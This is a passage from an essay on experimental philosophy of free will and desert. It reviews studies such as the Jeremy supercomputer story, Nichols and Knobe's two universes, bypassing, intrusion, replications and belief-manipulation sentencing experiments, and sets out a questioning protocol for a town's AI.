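Ruth and Omar each have an account of free will, but most of their neighbours don't, and asking them whether desert is compatible with determinism wouldn't help much. In *Surveying Freedom*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005) report that many people took "determinism" to mean the opposite of free will, and others thought it meant being resolute. So researchers in experimental philosophy, which uses surveys and experiments to study philosophical questions, usually describe a determined world in plain words and ask about somebody who lives in it. If a neighbour says that a robber in such a world deserves blame, her judgment doesn't seem to rest on undetermined control, but it does seem to if she withdraws the blame.

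This only works if the neighbour has understood the story. She may read that everything Jeremy does follows from the distant past and still imagine that he could either enter the bank or walk away. We would then learn how she judges a man with undetermined control, but not how she judges a man without it. Or she may imagine that Jeremy's body would carry him into the bank whatever he wanted, and refuse to blame him for that reason, which has nothing to do with determinism. Researchers have found signs of both mistakes, and they disagree about how much of the earlier evidence is still sound.

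### The supercomputer and the two universes

The best-known story of this kind is about a bank robber called Jeremy. Nahmias and colleagues (two compatibilists and two incompatibilists) asked students to imagine that people in the next century discover all the laws of nature and build a supercomputer that can deduce the entire future from those laws and the current state of the world. In 2150, twenty years before Jeremy's birth, the computer predicts that he will rob a certain bank at 6 pm on 26 January 2195, and he does. Most students thought this scenario was impossible. The researchers told them to imagine it had happened anyway, then asked one question about Jeremy.

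Of 21 students, 16 (76%) said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will. In another group of 18, 15 (83%) said that he was morally blameworthy, though later articles often report this figure as a judgment about moral responsibility. Other students answered questions about versions in which Jeremy saves a child from a burning building or goes jogging, or said whether he could have chosen not to do what he did.

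| What Jeremy does | Of his own free will | Deserves moral blame or praise | Could have chosen not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robs a bank | 76% | 83% | 67% |
| Saves a child | 68% | 88% | 38% |
| Goes jogging | 79% | Not asked | 43% |

(Each figure comes from a separate group of 14 to 22 students. The questions about blame and praise used the words "morally blameworthy" and "morally praiseworthy".)

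These percentages are rough because the groups were small. With 21 people, an observed 76% is consistent with a true share from about 55% to 90%. Still, there was a majority in every group asked about free will, blame or praise.

The results in the last column are less consistent. Most students thought Jeremy saved the child freely and deserved praise for it, but most of those who answered the other question thought he could not have chosen otherwise. Frankfurt would accept that combination. The combination may also matter for the scientist's prize, because people might require less control for credit than for blame. But different students answered each question, so we can't tell whether any student held both views.

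Readers of the supercomputer story might notice the prediction and overlook the causes behind it. Nahmias and colleagues therefore wrote a second story, set in a world where genes and upbringing completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. The selfish Jerksons adopt Fred, and the kindly Kindersons adopt his identical twin, Barney. Years later each man finds a wallet containing $1,000. Fred keeps the money and Barney returns it. Readers learn that each would have done what the other did if he had grown up in the other family. Of 34 students, 26 (76%) said that both men acted of their own free will. In another group, smaller majorities thought Fred blameworthy (60%) and Barney praiseworthy (64%). The researchers concluded only that most people don't show incompatibilist intuitions in such cases, which is weaker than claiming that most people are compatibilists.

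Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, got a very different result by asking a more general question. They told students at the University of Utah about two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including a man's decision to have French fries for lunch. Universe B is the same except that human decisions do not have to turn out as they do. Some students then had to say whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, and 86% said no. (Some later articles give this figure as 84%.) Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these students, 72% said Bill was fully morally responsible.

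The two majorities contradict each other, because Bill can't be fully responsible if nobody in Universe A can be. When Nichols and Knobe cut his story to a single sentence, 50% still said that he could be fully responsible, so the contradiction probably can't be fully explained by the details of the crime making readers forget which universe he lived in.

Nichols and Knobe suspected that emotion made the difference, so they asked students about two specific wrongdoers in Universe A. About 64% said that a serial rapist could be fully responsible, but only 23% said the same of a tax cheat. Nichols and Knobe thought the most likely explanation was that people have an incompatibilist standard and strong feeling interferes with their use of it. They also considered that feeling might be essential to judging responsibility well, which is close to P. F. Strawson's view and would make the verdict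 on Bill the one to trust. A third possibility was that people judge individuals by a fast, unconscious process that doesn't draw on their general beliefs about determinism. When Nichols and Knobe pointed out the contradiction to 19 students and asked which judgment they would keep, ten kept the general principle and nine kept the verdict on Bill.

Researchers have also varied conditions other than determinism. Nichols and Knobe describe an experiment by Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2006) in which kidnappers give a man a drug that makes him unable to disobey and order him to do something immoral. Participants held him more responsible if he had wanted to do it all along, which fits Frankfurt's account. But their ratings were fairly low in both versions, so they did not consider him fully responsible even when he had wanted to do it.

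Nahmias and colleagues also ran pilot studies about a man whose brain somebody had manipulated to make him deliberate and act in a certain way. Almost everyone said that he was neither free nor responsible. If that holds up in larger studies, most people distinguish between ordinary causes and manipulation by a neuroscientist, as Omar would like to do. Pereboom argues that there is no relevant difference between them. The pilot studies suggest that people don't start out agreeing with him, though they can't show that he is wrong.

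### Replications and other countries

Emotion explained much less than Nichols and Knobe had thought. In 2014 Adam Feltz and Florian Cova combined several unpublished replications in a meta-analysis. They found that the emotional strength of a case affected people's answers but accounted for only 1% of the variation in them. For yes-or-no answers, that is a gap of roughly ten percentage points, compared with 41 in the original experiment. Emotion is therefore a poor explanation for why 72% held Bill responsible, and the contrast with the general question remains unexplained.

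Answers to the general question may not be stable either. In *Do People Understand Determinism?*, Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer gave the description of the two universes to 75 people recruited online. About 51% agreed that responsibility was possible in the determined universe, compared with 14% of the students in Utah. This was not an exact replication, since the new question left out the word "fully" and the sample was different, but those are small changes for such a large difference. Answers to the supercomputer story stayed close to the original figures, with 70% of participants agreeing that there was free will and 86% that there was responsibility.

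Responses to another story were similarly unstable. In *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*, Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves found that people tended to treat free will and responsibility as incompatible with determinism. Their story stressed that a man called Jim only ever has one choice open to him. When Murray and colleagues reused it, the average rating for free will was 4.72, compared with 3.02 in the original study, though the questions again differed somewhat.

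Experimental philosophy as a whole has a fairly good replication record. In *Estimating the reproducibility of experimental philosophy*, Cova, Strickland and colleagues (2021) had 20 research teams in eight countries repeat 40 studies, and about 70% of the results held up. One of the 40 was an earlier study of free will by Nichols. The effect appeared again but was smaller (0.44 instead of 0.75), according to *Folk Intuitions on Free Will*, an entry in FORRT's public register of replications. The register lists mixed results for the theory that people believe in free will partly because they want to punish. Its entry *Free to punish* reports that Monroe and Ysidron (2021) confirmed one part of the theory, that people see more free will in someone who acts immorally than in someone who does something neutral.

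Nearly all of these participants lived in the United States. The main exception is in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues, 2019), which reports a survey of 5,268 people in 20 countries and 16 languages. About half of them read a version of the story about Bill, set in a determined universe. The others read a version of Frankfurt's example, in which scientists would have made a man, Martin, kill a friend if he had not decided to do it himself. Neither man has an alternative, but Martin is the source of the killing, while Bill is not the ultimate source of what he does, since its causes go back to the beginning of the universe.

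Overall, participants tended to hold both men responsible. In the United States, Europe and the Middle East, people saw more freedom and control in the killer who was the source of his act, and assigned him more blame and punishment. For Asian participants, this made little difference. In all cultures, people who did better on a short test of cognitive reflection were more likely to see free will as incompatible with determinism. (One question on the test asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. The answer that comes to mind is 100 minutes, and the correct one is five.)

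The comparison between the two killers is imperfect because people in different countries may see their motives differently. Bill murders his family to be with his secretary, while Martin kills his wife's lover. Both stories are also about murder, so they can't show how people judge small wrongs or good deeds. Of those who read about Bill, 31% failed the comprehension question because they said that earlier events had not brought about the murder. The main analysis excluded these people, but including them didn't change the key finding.

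### Bypassing

Dylan Murray and Eddy Nahmias think that many people who deny responsibility in a determined world may be imagining bypassing, meaning that events cause a person's actions without going through his beliefs, desires and decisions. (Dylan Murray is not the Samuel Murray who worked with Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer.) Determinism doesn't imply bypassing, just as it doesn't imply fatalism, because Jeremy's desire for money can still be one of the causes of the robbery.

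Study participants tend to say that the actions of people in a determined universe don't depend on those people's beliefs and values. Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, credits Murray and Nahmias with discovering this and notes that many later studies have found it too. So the 86% who denied responsibility in Universe A may have been thinking of people whose thoughts had no influence on their behaviour. Omar would also deny that such people deserve blame, since someone whose beliefs never affect what he does can't act on reasons.

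An earlier experiment by Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran (2007) makes this explanation more plausible. People held agents less responsible for determined decisions when the decisions were described in terms of chemical reactions in the brain rather than thoughts and desires. If determinism alone lowered these judgments, the two descriptions should have lowered them equally. FORRT's *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Mechanism* records a successful replication.

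### Intrusion of indeterminism

People who say that Jeremy acted freely may have misread the story in the opposite direction. Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, call this intrusion. Readers always add their own details to a story, and intrusion happens when those details contradict it. Someone who assumes that human choices are always open might keep assuming this even when the story rules it out. Nadelhoffer was re-examining his own evidence, since he had been one of the researchers behind the supercomputer study.

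The researchers recruited people in the United States through an online marketplace and analysed the answers of 1,296 of them. Each person read one of twelve versions of a story. Half of the versions used the supercomputer. The rest described a universe that restarts repeatedly from the same conditions and always turns out the same way, which the researchers called the rollback story. In eight versions, either Jeremy or a robot robbed a bank or saved a child. The other four were abstract and mentioned only that a person's or a robot's actions were predictable or always repeated.

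Participants rated their agreement with statements about free will and responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated statements that Nadelhoffer and colleagues took to be signs of intrusion, such as that Jeremy had the ability to change his mind. Finally, they used a slider from 0 to 100 to estimate the chance that he would act differently from what the computer had predicted or, in the rollback versions, from what he had done before. The correct answer is zero if the world is determined.

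About 93% of participants recognised that the story was deterministic when asked to agree or disagree with a restatement of it. The researchers excluded the other 88. Nevertheless, 50% of those who read about a particular act gave a chance above zero, as did 64% of those who read an abstract version (68% according to the article's discussion). Participants who gave a chance above zero were much more likely to see free will in the story.

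| Version | Saw free will, among those who gave zero chance | Saw free will, among those who gave a higher chance |
|---|---|---|
| A particular act | 27% | 52% |
| Abstract | 13% | 45% |

The table combines the versions about people with those about robots, and participants were far less willing to say that a robot had free will. Even among those who read about a human and gave zero chance, only 39% said he was free, about half of the 76% in the original study.

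Whether the act was robbing a bank or saving a child made no difference to ratings of free will or intrusion. The type of agent mattered a great deal. In the stories about particular acts, it accounted for 30% of the variation in free will ratings and 13% of the variation in intrusion, after the researchers had set aside the effects of other factors. Intrusion was also less common with the rollback story. Among those who read about a particular act, about 77% thought the supercomputer story was impossible, compared with 56% for the rollback story, perhaps because people have seen confident predictions fail.

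Compatibilists can object that the statements about intrusion are ambiguous. When participants agreed that Jeremy had the ability to change his mind, they may have meant only that he would have changed it if he had seen a good reason to, which is possible in a determined world. Nadelhoffer and colleagues answer that the robot would also have acted differently in different circumstances, but participants were less inclined to agree with such statements about it. The slider answers are also harder to explain in this way, because participants used the slider to estimate what Jeremy will do in the circumstances of the story. However, someone who put the chance at 2 may only have doubted that any computer is perfect, and the researchers counted that answer as intrusion.

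Their own statistics raise another difficulty. They compared two explanations of why people gave Jeremy a higher chance than the robot of doing something different. One is that readers first see Jeremy as free and then infer that he might surprise the computer. The other is that they first assume he might surprise the computer and conclude that he is free. Only the first explanation fitted the data, and it did so in all four of their analyses. If it is correct, excluding everyone who gave a chance above zero removes many of the people most inclined to see Jeremy as free, and 39% underestimates how many people are compatibilists. (Analyses of this kind are weak evidence about what causes what, since nobody varied people's judgments of freedom directly.)

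### When people make both mistakes

Murray and colleagues looked for both mistakes in the same people. Each of their 556 participants read one of seven stories from earlier research and then rated statements about it. These are examples from the supercomputer version:

- Bypassing: it makes no sense to say that Jeremy made his own choice to rob the bank.
- Fatalism: he would have ended up robbing the bank no matter what he tried to do.
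- Intrusion: there was at least a slight chance that he could have chosen not to rob it, even with exactly the same past and laws of nature.

Bypassing appeared in 69% of participants' answers, fatalism in 82% and intrusion in 55%. Sixteen people, fewer than 3%, made none of these errors, and 34% made all three. Once the researchers took the other errors into account, fatalism had no clear effect on judgments of free will or responsibility, but bypassing and intrusion did have one.

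| Errors | Average rating of free will (1 to 7) | Average rating of responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bypassing nor intrusion | 4.16 | 5.39 |
| Bypassing without intrusion | 2.69 | 3.61 |
| Intrusion without bypassing | 5.26 | 5.64 |
| Both | 5.31 | 5.38 |

People who made neither error were close to neutral about free will, but they clearly leaned towards saying that people in a determined world can be responsible. They therefore seem more compatibilist about responsibility than one might expect from the 39% in the earlier experiment. The researcher's choice of word also matters, because people may agree that someone is responsible without agreeing that he has free will.

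These answers may not all have been errors. The researchers counted agreement that it is "not up to Jeremy" whether to rob the bank as a sign of bypassing, but a thoughtful libertarian like Ruth would say that about a determined world. They reply that, in an earlier study, people who agreed with this statement also tended to agree that Jeremy's wants and beliefs had no effect on what he did. But that is only a tendency across the group, and Ruth might be an exception. The statements about fatalism have a similar problem, because a participant who agrees that Jeremy will rob the bank "no matter what" may only mean that the computer is never wrong.

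### Misreading or real belief

Knobe argues that researchers should stop trying to correct these answers. Suppose some people surveyed about abortion say that an aborted fetus goes to hell. A researcher may think they are badly mistaken, but she shouldn't rewrite the question until nobody gives that answer, because it is what those people believe. In the same way, Knobe thinks people really do believe that determinism would make normal human agency impossible.

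His best evidence is that people answer differently about machines. They say that a person's actions in a determined universe would not depend on her beliefs and values, but that a computer's output would still depend on its data and code. If they had misunderstood what it means for the past to cause everything, they should have made the same mistake about the computer. They also think that someone in a determined universe could crave ice cream and give in, but not that she could crave it and resist. These answers seem to reflect a theory about human beings rather than a misreading of the scenario.

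But even if people sincerely believe that determinism involves bypassing, we can't infer from this what they think desert requires. If a neighbour believes that Jeremy's desires would have no effect in a determined world, she may excuse him for that reason alone. She could give up that belief, keep the same standard for desert and start to blame him. An AI that wants to know what her verdict depends on should therefore ask about bypassing separately, whether or not we call her belief a mistake.

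Samuel Murray replied to Knobe that many people give inconsistent answers, agreeing both that Jeremy will rob the bank no matter what and that there is a slight chance he won't. Murray takes this as evidence that ordinary people have no concept of determinism, and so no view about it for researchers to discover. Knobe thinks people have conflicting intuitions about determinism, much as philosophers do, except that most people don't spend decades trying to resolve the conflict. Both agreed that inconsistent answers alone can't settle which of them is right.

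Questionnaires avoid some of the problems with stories. Oisín Deery, Taylor Davis and Jasmine Carey designed the Free-Will Intuitions Scale, which measures people's intuitions without making them choose a verdict on a case. The results suggest that one person can have both compatibilist and incompatibilist intuitions. The Free Will Inventory, by Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2014), measures beliefs about free will, determinism and dualism, the view that the mind is distinct from the body. Keeping these beliefs apart is useful because Wisniewski, Deutschländer and Haynes (2019) found in several cultures that belief in dualism predicts belief in free will better than views about determinism do. A neighbour who thinks that Jeremy deserves prison because his soul chose the robbery may never have considered whether the choice was determined.

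### A protocol for labelling a judgment

Most of these studies asked about free will, blame or responsibility. Some asked how much punishment somebody deserved, but none of the questions ruled out deterrence as a reason. This could matter a good deal, because some evidence suggests that incompatibilist answers become more common when researchers explicitly mention reasons other than retribution for holding an offender responsible. Some people who look like compatibilists about desert may only want to protect the public from a dangerous person.

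The town's AI could use the following procedure to find out what a resident's verdict on Jeremy rests on. It would avoid the worst problems, though nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

1. **Separate desert from usefulness.** Ask whether Jeremy deserves prison, and then whether he would deserve to suffer at all if this could protect, deter or reform nobody. Caruso and Morris's all-knowing judge provides a ready-made case. Ask a parallel question about the scientist, whose prize might encourage no further research.
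2. **Change only the determinism.** Describe one robber in a determined world and another, otherwise identical, whose choice the past did not settle. Use the rollback story, which people find easier to accept than the supercomputer, and avoid the word "determinism".
3. **Check understanding with questions that the story doesn't answer word for word.** If the universe started over, could Jeremy do something else? (No.) Did his desire for the money help to cause the robbery? (Yes, and the story should make this clear.) Could he have stayed at home if he had wanted something different? (Yes.) Then ask the same questions about a robot. If the resident gets only the human case wrong, she probably has a special view of human beings and has not just misread the story.
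4. **Vary the order.** People may answer the checks in a way that fits a verdict they have already given. A survey can put the checks first for half of its participants. With one resident, the AI can repeat the questions on another day in a different order.
5. **Vary the case.** Include a minor wrong such as tax evasion, a serious crime, a good deed and a general question with no story. Add the addicted and manipulated robbers to see whether the resident cares about responsiveness to reasons, about approval of one's own desires or about who caused them.
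6. **Show the resident any contradictions.** Let her keep one judgment, revise both or say that she can't decide. Nichols and Knobe's 19 students split almost evenly when they had to choose, so the AI shouldn't assume that the general principle will win.

If the resident fails a check, the AI can explain the relevant fact about the story and ask again, but it should keep both sets of answers. Nahmias and colleagues warn that explaining the implications of determinism can easily turn into arguing for one side. The danger may not be very great, because when one of them, a compatibilist, surveyed his students after two weeks of classes on free will, 83% said that Fred and Barney acted freely, compared with 76% of students who had not taken the classes.

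The AI could then compare the resident's answers with the patterns below. Except in the last row, the labels apply only to a resident who still thinks the robber deserves something when punishment would do no good.

| Pattern of answers | What the AI may conclude |
|---|---|
| Both robbers deserve punishment, and she passes the checks | Her verdict probably doesn't depend on undetermined control. |
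| Only the undetermined robber deserves it, and she passes the checks | Her verdict probably depends on undetermined control. |
| Both deserve it, but she thinks the determined robber might have done otherwise | She may require undetermined control and have imagined it in both cases. |
| Only the undetermined robber deserves it, but she thinks the other's desires made no difference | She may object to bypassing and not to determinism. |
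| Her answers change between the general question and particular cases | She may have both kinds of intuition, and the AI should record both. |
| Neither robber deserves anything once punishment does no good | She may be a skeptic, or may think that desert depends on good consequences. |

The AI should attach a credence to each label, since even careful people give different answers on different days. It also shouldn't guess a label from survey percentages. If 76% of a group say Jeremy acted freely, that is very weak evidence about what one resident thinks Jeremy needed in order to deserve prison.

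Ruth should answer the same questions as everyone else. She says that desert requires undetermined control, but she might pass every check and still insist that the determined robber deserves prison, even if punishing him would do no one any good. In that case, her verdict would not rest on the account of free will she defends in arguments.

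## Testing whether desert judgments change when beliefs about free will change

Stories about determined worlds can show what Ruth thinks about people in such a world while she still believes that her own world is different. Suppose instead that she reads physics and neuroscience and comes to believe that prior causes determined everything Jeremy did. If she has described her own values correctly, she should stop thinking that he deserves prison, but she might remain just as convinced that he does.

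People are often wrong about what their practices rest on. If a man says he avoids pork because it spreads disease, but still won't touch it after a vet has convinced him it is safe, then disease was not his reason, or at least not his only one. Similarly, if Ruth stops believing in undetermined control and her verdict on Jeremy disappears too, the belief was supporting the verdict; otherwise, the belief may only have accompanied it. The town's AI thinks that nobody has undetermined control, so it needs to know whether Ruth would give up her verdict if she agreed.

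A verdict can also stay the same for less interesting reasons. Ruth may not really have changed her mind about free will, she may want Jeremy locked up for everyone's safety, or she may not have thought through what her new belief implies. A good test would change people's beliefs about free will substantially, ask about punishment that benefits nobody, and give people time to think. Most experiments so far fall short on at least one of these.

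### Experiments that weaken belief in free will

*Free Will and Punishment* (Shariff, Greene and colleagues, 2014) begins with a survey of 244 Americans. People who believed more strongly in free will were more supportive of retributive punishment, even after the researchers controlled for religion, politics and education. Belief in free will had no clear relationship with support for punishment that benefits society. We should expect this pattern if people think that desert requires free will and deterrence doesn't, but a survey can't show which attitude came first.

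The researchers then tried to change people's belief in free will. In one experiment, 46 students read one of two passages from a book by the biologist Francis Crick. One passage rejected free will and described human behaviour as mechanical, and the other was on an unrelated subject. The students then recommended a sentence for a man who had beaten someone to death. Deterrence and reform were poor reasons to imprison him, because he would first spend two years in a treatment that was nearly 100% effective, and the prosecution and defence agreed that further detention would not deter anyone else. The students chose from seven options, from treatment alone (1) through two years in prison (2), five years (3) and ten years (4) up to life without parole (7).

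In another experiment, 88 students read either articles about brain imaging, which did not mention free will, or articles about nuclear power and headaches. The researchers also followed students through a ten-week neuroscience course and compared them with geography students.

| What people read or studied | Average sentence without it, or before it | Average sentence with it, or after it |
|---|---|---|
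| Crick's passage against free will | 3.96 | 2.91 |
| Articles about brain imaging | 3.83 | 3.10 |
| A neuroscience course | 3.41 | 2.91 |
| A geography course, for comparison | 3.32 | 3.08 |

The students who read Crick's passage against free will recommended sentences of about five years instead of about ten. Those who read about brain imaging also blamed the killer less (5.48 instead of 6.03 on a scale from 1 to 7), and the drop in blame statistically accounted for part of the drop in punishment. The neuroscience course is weaker evidence. Recommended sentences fell among the neuroscience students and not significantly among the geography students, but the difference between the two classes could easily have been due to chance. The neuroscience students who felt they had learned most about the brain became more lenient, but those with better grades did not.

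Even if these results are right, weakening belief in free will left most of the blame and a good deal of the punishment in place. After reading that free will is an illusion, students still recommended an average of about five years in prison for a reformed man, even though imprisoning him would deter nobody. However, reading a few pages of Crick doesn't turn many people into skeptics, so we can't tell how much punishment people would still want if they stopped believing in free will entirely.

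Later experiments have mostly failed to find the effect. *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. On average, the experiments lowered belief in free will by 0.29 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary) and raised belief in determinism by 0.17, both small changes. In the nine experiments on punishment, sentences fell by an average of 0.15 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.36 to a rise of 0.07. The smaller experiments tended to show larger effects, which often means that disappointing results have gone unpublished. When the researchers corrected for this, the effect on punishment disappeared, though they warned that the correction was unreliable with so few experiments. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) were among those who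 found no effect on blame or punishment.

The nine experiments can't show whether beliefs about free will affect punishment. A rough calculation suggests that any effect could be too small for them to detect. In the survey by Shariff and colleagues, people whose belief in free will was one standard deviation weaker supported retribution about 0.24 standard deviations less. If the weaker belief caused all of this difference, a text that lowers belief by 0.29 standard deviations should lower support for retribution by only about 0.07 (0.29 × 0.24). An experiment would need more than 3,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small. The nine experiments do count against an average effect as large as the 0.82 found in the Crick experiment.

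A small change in belief is also a poor test of someone like Ruth. If reading Crick lowers her credence in undetermined control from 0.9 to 0.8, she still thinks Jeremy probably had it, and she can recommend the same sentence without inconsistency.

The texts against free will slightly lowered belief in free will, but they also lowered belief in dualism by about as much and raised belief in fate. Someone who became more lenient might therefore have been responding to the thought that Jeremy has no soul, or that he would have robbed the bank no matter what he wanted. *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will* reports that the change in belief seemed to last for a week in one experiment. It did not last in a further experiment, in which the researchers made sure that participants did not connect the later questions with the text. Some participants in the earlier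 experiment may only have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Genschow, Cracco and colleagues suggest several reasons why a change of belief might not affect punishment. The new belief may be too weak to affect anything else, or it may fade before people answer the question about punishment. Some people may also have firm moral convictions that they keep separate from their views about free will. If so, those views accompany their judgments about desert without influencing them. No experiment of this kind has yet distinguished these people from those whose beliefs barely changed.

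### Judges

Students who choose a sentence in a laboratory have no training in sentencing and know that nobody will serve it. In *The double-edged sword*, Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012) gave 181 US state trial judges a hypothetical case, based on a real one, about a criminal diagnosed with psychopathy. Some of the judges also read expert testimony about a biological cause of his condition. The title refers to the worry that such evidence could help a defendant by making him seem less responsible, or harm him by suggesting he will always be dangerous.

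On the whole, the biological evidence helped the defendant. The average sentence was 13.93 years without it and 12.83 years with it, about 8% shorter. The share of judges who listed mitigating factors rose from 29.7% to 47.8%. Most judges (86.7%) still listed aggravating factors, but those who read the biological evidence considered psychopathy less aggravating. According to Time's *My Brain Made Me Do It*, the testimony influenced judges' reasoning more when the defence presented it than when the prosecution did.

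This doesn't show that the judges regarded determinism as an excuse. Nobody told them that all behaviour has causes beyond a person's control, which would apply to every defendant they had sentenced. They may have thought that this man's brain made it unusually hard for him to recognise moral reasons. Omar, a compatibilist, could reduce a sentence on those grounds without changing his view of free will.

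The length of a sentence is also an unreliable measure of what a judge thinks someone deserves. *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments* (2019) points out that studies have often relied on a single measure of punishment, which combines competing motives. If a judge takes three years off because a man is less responsible and adds two because he seems more dangerous, we see only a one-year reduction.

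In *Professional judges' disbelief in free will does not decrease punishment*, Genschow, Rigoni and colleagues tested the effect of the belief more directly. They had 87 German judges read one of two passages from Crick's book and then sentence the offenders in ten cases, most of them killings. The judges who read the passage against free will scored lower on a combined measure of belief in free will, dualism and indeterminism (4.48 versus 4.86). Their sentences averaged 110 months, compared with 115 months in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

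The researchers suggest that training and published sentences may keep judges from being swayed by a text. But most of these judges had little experience of criminal law, with an average of under three years. The study was also too small to rule out an effect as large as the one Aspinwall and colleagues found, since its results are compatible with anything from a reduction of nearly two years to an increase of about one year. The judges who had read the passage against free will said they focused more on retribution than on deterrence, while the others showed no clear preference. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that disbelief in free will weakens retribution.

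### When the wish to punish comes first

Support for retribution may also strengthen belief in free will. In *Free to punish* (2014), Clark, Luguri and colleagues proposed that people believe in free will partly because they want to hold others responsible for wrongdoing. On this account, Ruth's indignation at the robbery is one reason she thinks Jeremy could have walked past the bank.

Five studies tested whether wanting to punish people strengthens belief in free will. *Just World Theory, Free Will, and Apathy* (Miessler, 2015) summarises some of the results. People reported a stronger belief in free will after considering an immoral action than after considering a neutral one, and a greater desire to punish explained the difference. The belief was also stronger among people who thought there was a cheater among them. In Clark's dissertation, *A motivated account of free will belief*, participants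 thought morally bad historical figures had more freedom of choice than morally good ones.

Monroe and Ysidron's replication confirmed the part of the theory about individual wrongdoers, but it did not consistently find that an immoral act makes people believe more in free will in general. They proposed instead that people see free will in any behaviour that breaks a norm, whether bad, good or just strange. A man who wears a swimming costume to a funeral, for example, seems to have chosen it himself, because everything around him encourages him to dress differently.

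Clark, Winegard and Shariff (2019), in *Motivated free will belief*, answered with 14 new studies of 4,014 people, and the results supported both parts of the theory. In eight of the studies, the effects appeared even though participants thought the bad behaviour broke norms no more than the comparison behaviour, or even less, which is a good reply to the idea that norm-breaking explains everything. Clark and colleagues still conceded in the version published in 2021 that the evidence as a whole was "not dispositive". The effect on judgments about one wrongdoer seems fairly secure, but the effect on belief in everybody's free will is still disputed.

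If the theory is even partly right, the survey by Shariff and colleagues is harder to interpret, because retributive attitudes may lead some people to believe in free will. The theory would also affect how much the AI can learn from Ruth about whether undetermined control exists. Suppose her belief in it grows stronger whenever she reads about a terrible crime. The crime isn't evidence about the physics of choice, so the AI shouldn't treat her stronger belief as evidence either, though the belief might still be true.

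People may also adjust what they think free will requires. In *Forget the Folk*, Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019) told 106 students that humans have free will and can deserve praise and blame. They then gave some students an argument that our universe is deterministic and the others an argument that it isn't. Finally, they asked everyone whether people could have free will if all human behaviour were the inevitable result of prior causes. Of those who had read the argument for determinism, 44% said yes, compared with 21% of the others. Clark and colleagues think that determinism threatened the students' belief in responsibility, and that the students protected this belief by requiring less for free will.

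Their other evidence is mixed. In a further study, people became less compatibilist after reading that moral responsibility could survive without free will, which makes sense if compatibilism had helped them preserve their belief in responsibility. But in a study of 370 students, the researchers expected examples of a murder and a generous donation to make people more willing to accept the compatibilist kind of free will as sufficient for responsibility. The examples did, but they had about the same effect on answers about the libertarian kind, which people should have accepted as sufficient without the examples. Comprehension was also poor in the first study, where only 41% of the students who read the argument for determinism understood that the same past events would always lead to the same decision.

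### Our own world and other worlds

A person who keeps blaming Jeremy after accepting determinism may have believed all along, as a fallback, that people can deserve blame even if determinism is true. She need not be inconsistent or engaged in motivated reasoning. The philosophers Adina Roskies and Shaun Nichols tested something like this in 2008, after noticing that earlier experiments differed in which world they asked about. The supercomputer story, set in our own future, drew mostly compatibilist answers, while the general question about two universes concerned a world that need not be ours and drew mostly incompatibilist ones.

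Roskies and Nichols had half of their participants consider determinism in our own world and half in some other world. Latham (2019) reports in *The Conceptual Impossibility of Free Will Error Theory* that people were significantly more willing to say that there was free will when the determined world was our own. Clark and colleagues report the same pattern for moral responsibility. This is puzzling if people have one fixed standard, because whether free will requires undetermined control or only ordinary reasoned choice, the requirement should be the same in every world.

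Latham, following Roskies and Nichols, explains the pattern by saying that free will is a conditional concept, one with a built-in fallback. Many philosophers think our concept of water works in a similar way, because what counts as water elsewhere depends on what we find in our own lakes. Chemists discovered that the liquid there is H2O, so a different substance on a distant planet that only looked and tasted like water would not be water. But if chemists had found that other substance in our lakes, we would have called it water rather than concluding that there was no water.

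Applied to free will, the idea has two parts:

- If our world is indeterministic and people have the powers that libertarians describe, then free will consists in those powers, and nobody in any possible world has free will without them.
- If our world is deterministic and people have the powers that compatibilists describe, such as acting on reasons, then those powers are enough.

Latham sets out the consequences in a table. For simplicity, he assumes that people have libertarian powers in every indeterministic world and compatibilist powers in every deterministic world.

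| If our own world turns out to be | People in an indeterministic world | People in a deterministic world |
|---|---|---|
| Indeterministic | Have free will | Don't have free will |
| Deterministic | Have free will | Have free will |

The upper right cell explains why so many people sound like incompatibilists. More than 80% of Latham's participants thought our world is indeterministic, so they judged an imagined determined world by libertarian standards. But people in our world have free will whichever row describes it.

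Ruth could be like this. As long as she believes in undetermined control, she is right to say that desert requires it. If she learned that nobody has it, she could say that responding to reasons turned out to be what mattered, and still think that Jeremy deserves prison. Van Inwagen, who did much to make the consequence argument famous, wrote that science might conceivably give us compelling reasons to believe in determinism, and that "then, and only then," should we become compatibilists.

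Latham tested two predictions of the theory. First, if people who believe that our world is undetermined have a conditional concept, they should say that we would still have free will if our world turned out to be determined. Second, the minority who believe that our world is determined should deny free will to people in a determined world elsewhere when they imagine that ours is undetermined.

Neither prediction quite came true, because people were unsure in both cases. Latham thinks each group was torn between two answers. Someone who is sure that our world is indeterministic can imagine believing otherwise, but her real belief still influences her, so she is drawn to both standards. In support, he points out that people were unsure in exactly the cases the theory picks out and gave definite answers in the others. This explanation is reasonable, but these were also the most complicated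 cases, because people had to set aside their beliefs about the real world, and confusion alone might have produced the same result.

### How far the fallbacks go

Latham thinks that the concept has more than one fallback. He starts from the ordinary actions that we call free, such as those we choose after thinking about our reasons, and asks what they have in common that coerced or compulsive actions lack. Free will is the highest item on the following list that these actions really share:

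1. A deep fact about how the world works, such as a power to choose that is neither determined nor merely random.
2. A psychological capacity or a set of them, such as the ability to deliberate and act on reasons.
3. A functional or social difference, which may be no more than our practice of treating some actions as free and others as unfree.

One could take a last step and say that free actions don't need to have anything in common except that we call them free. Latham doesn't, because then anything could count as free will.

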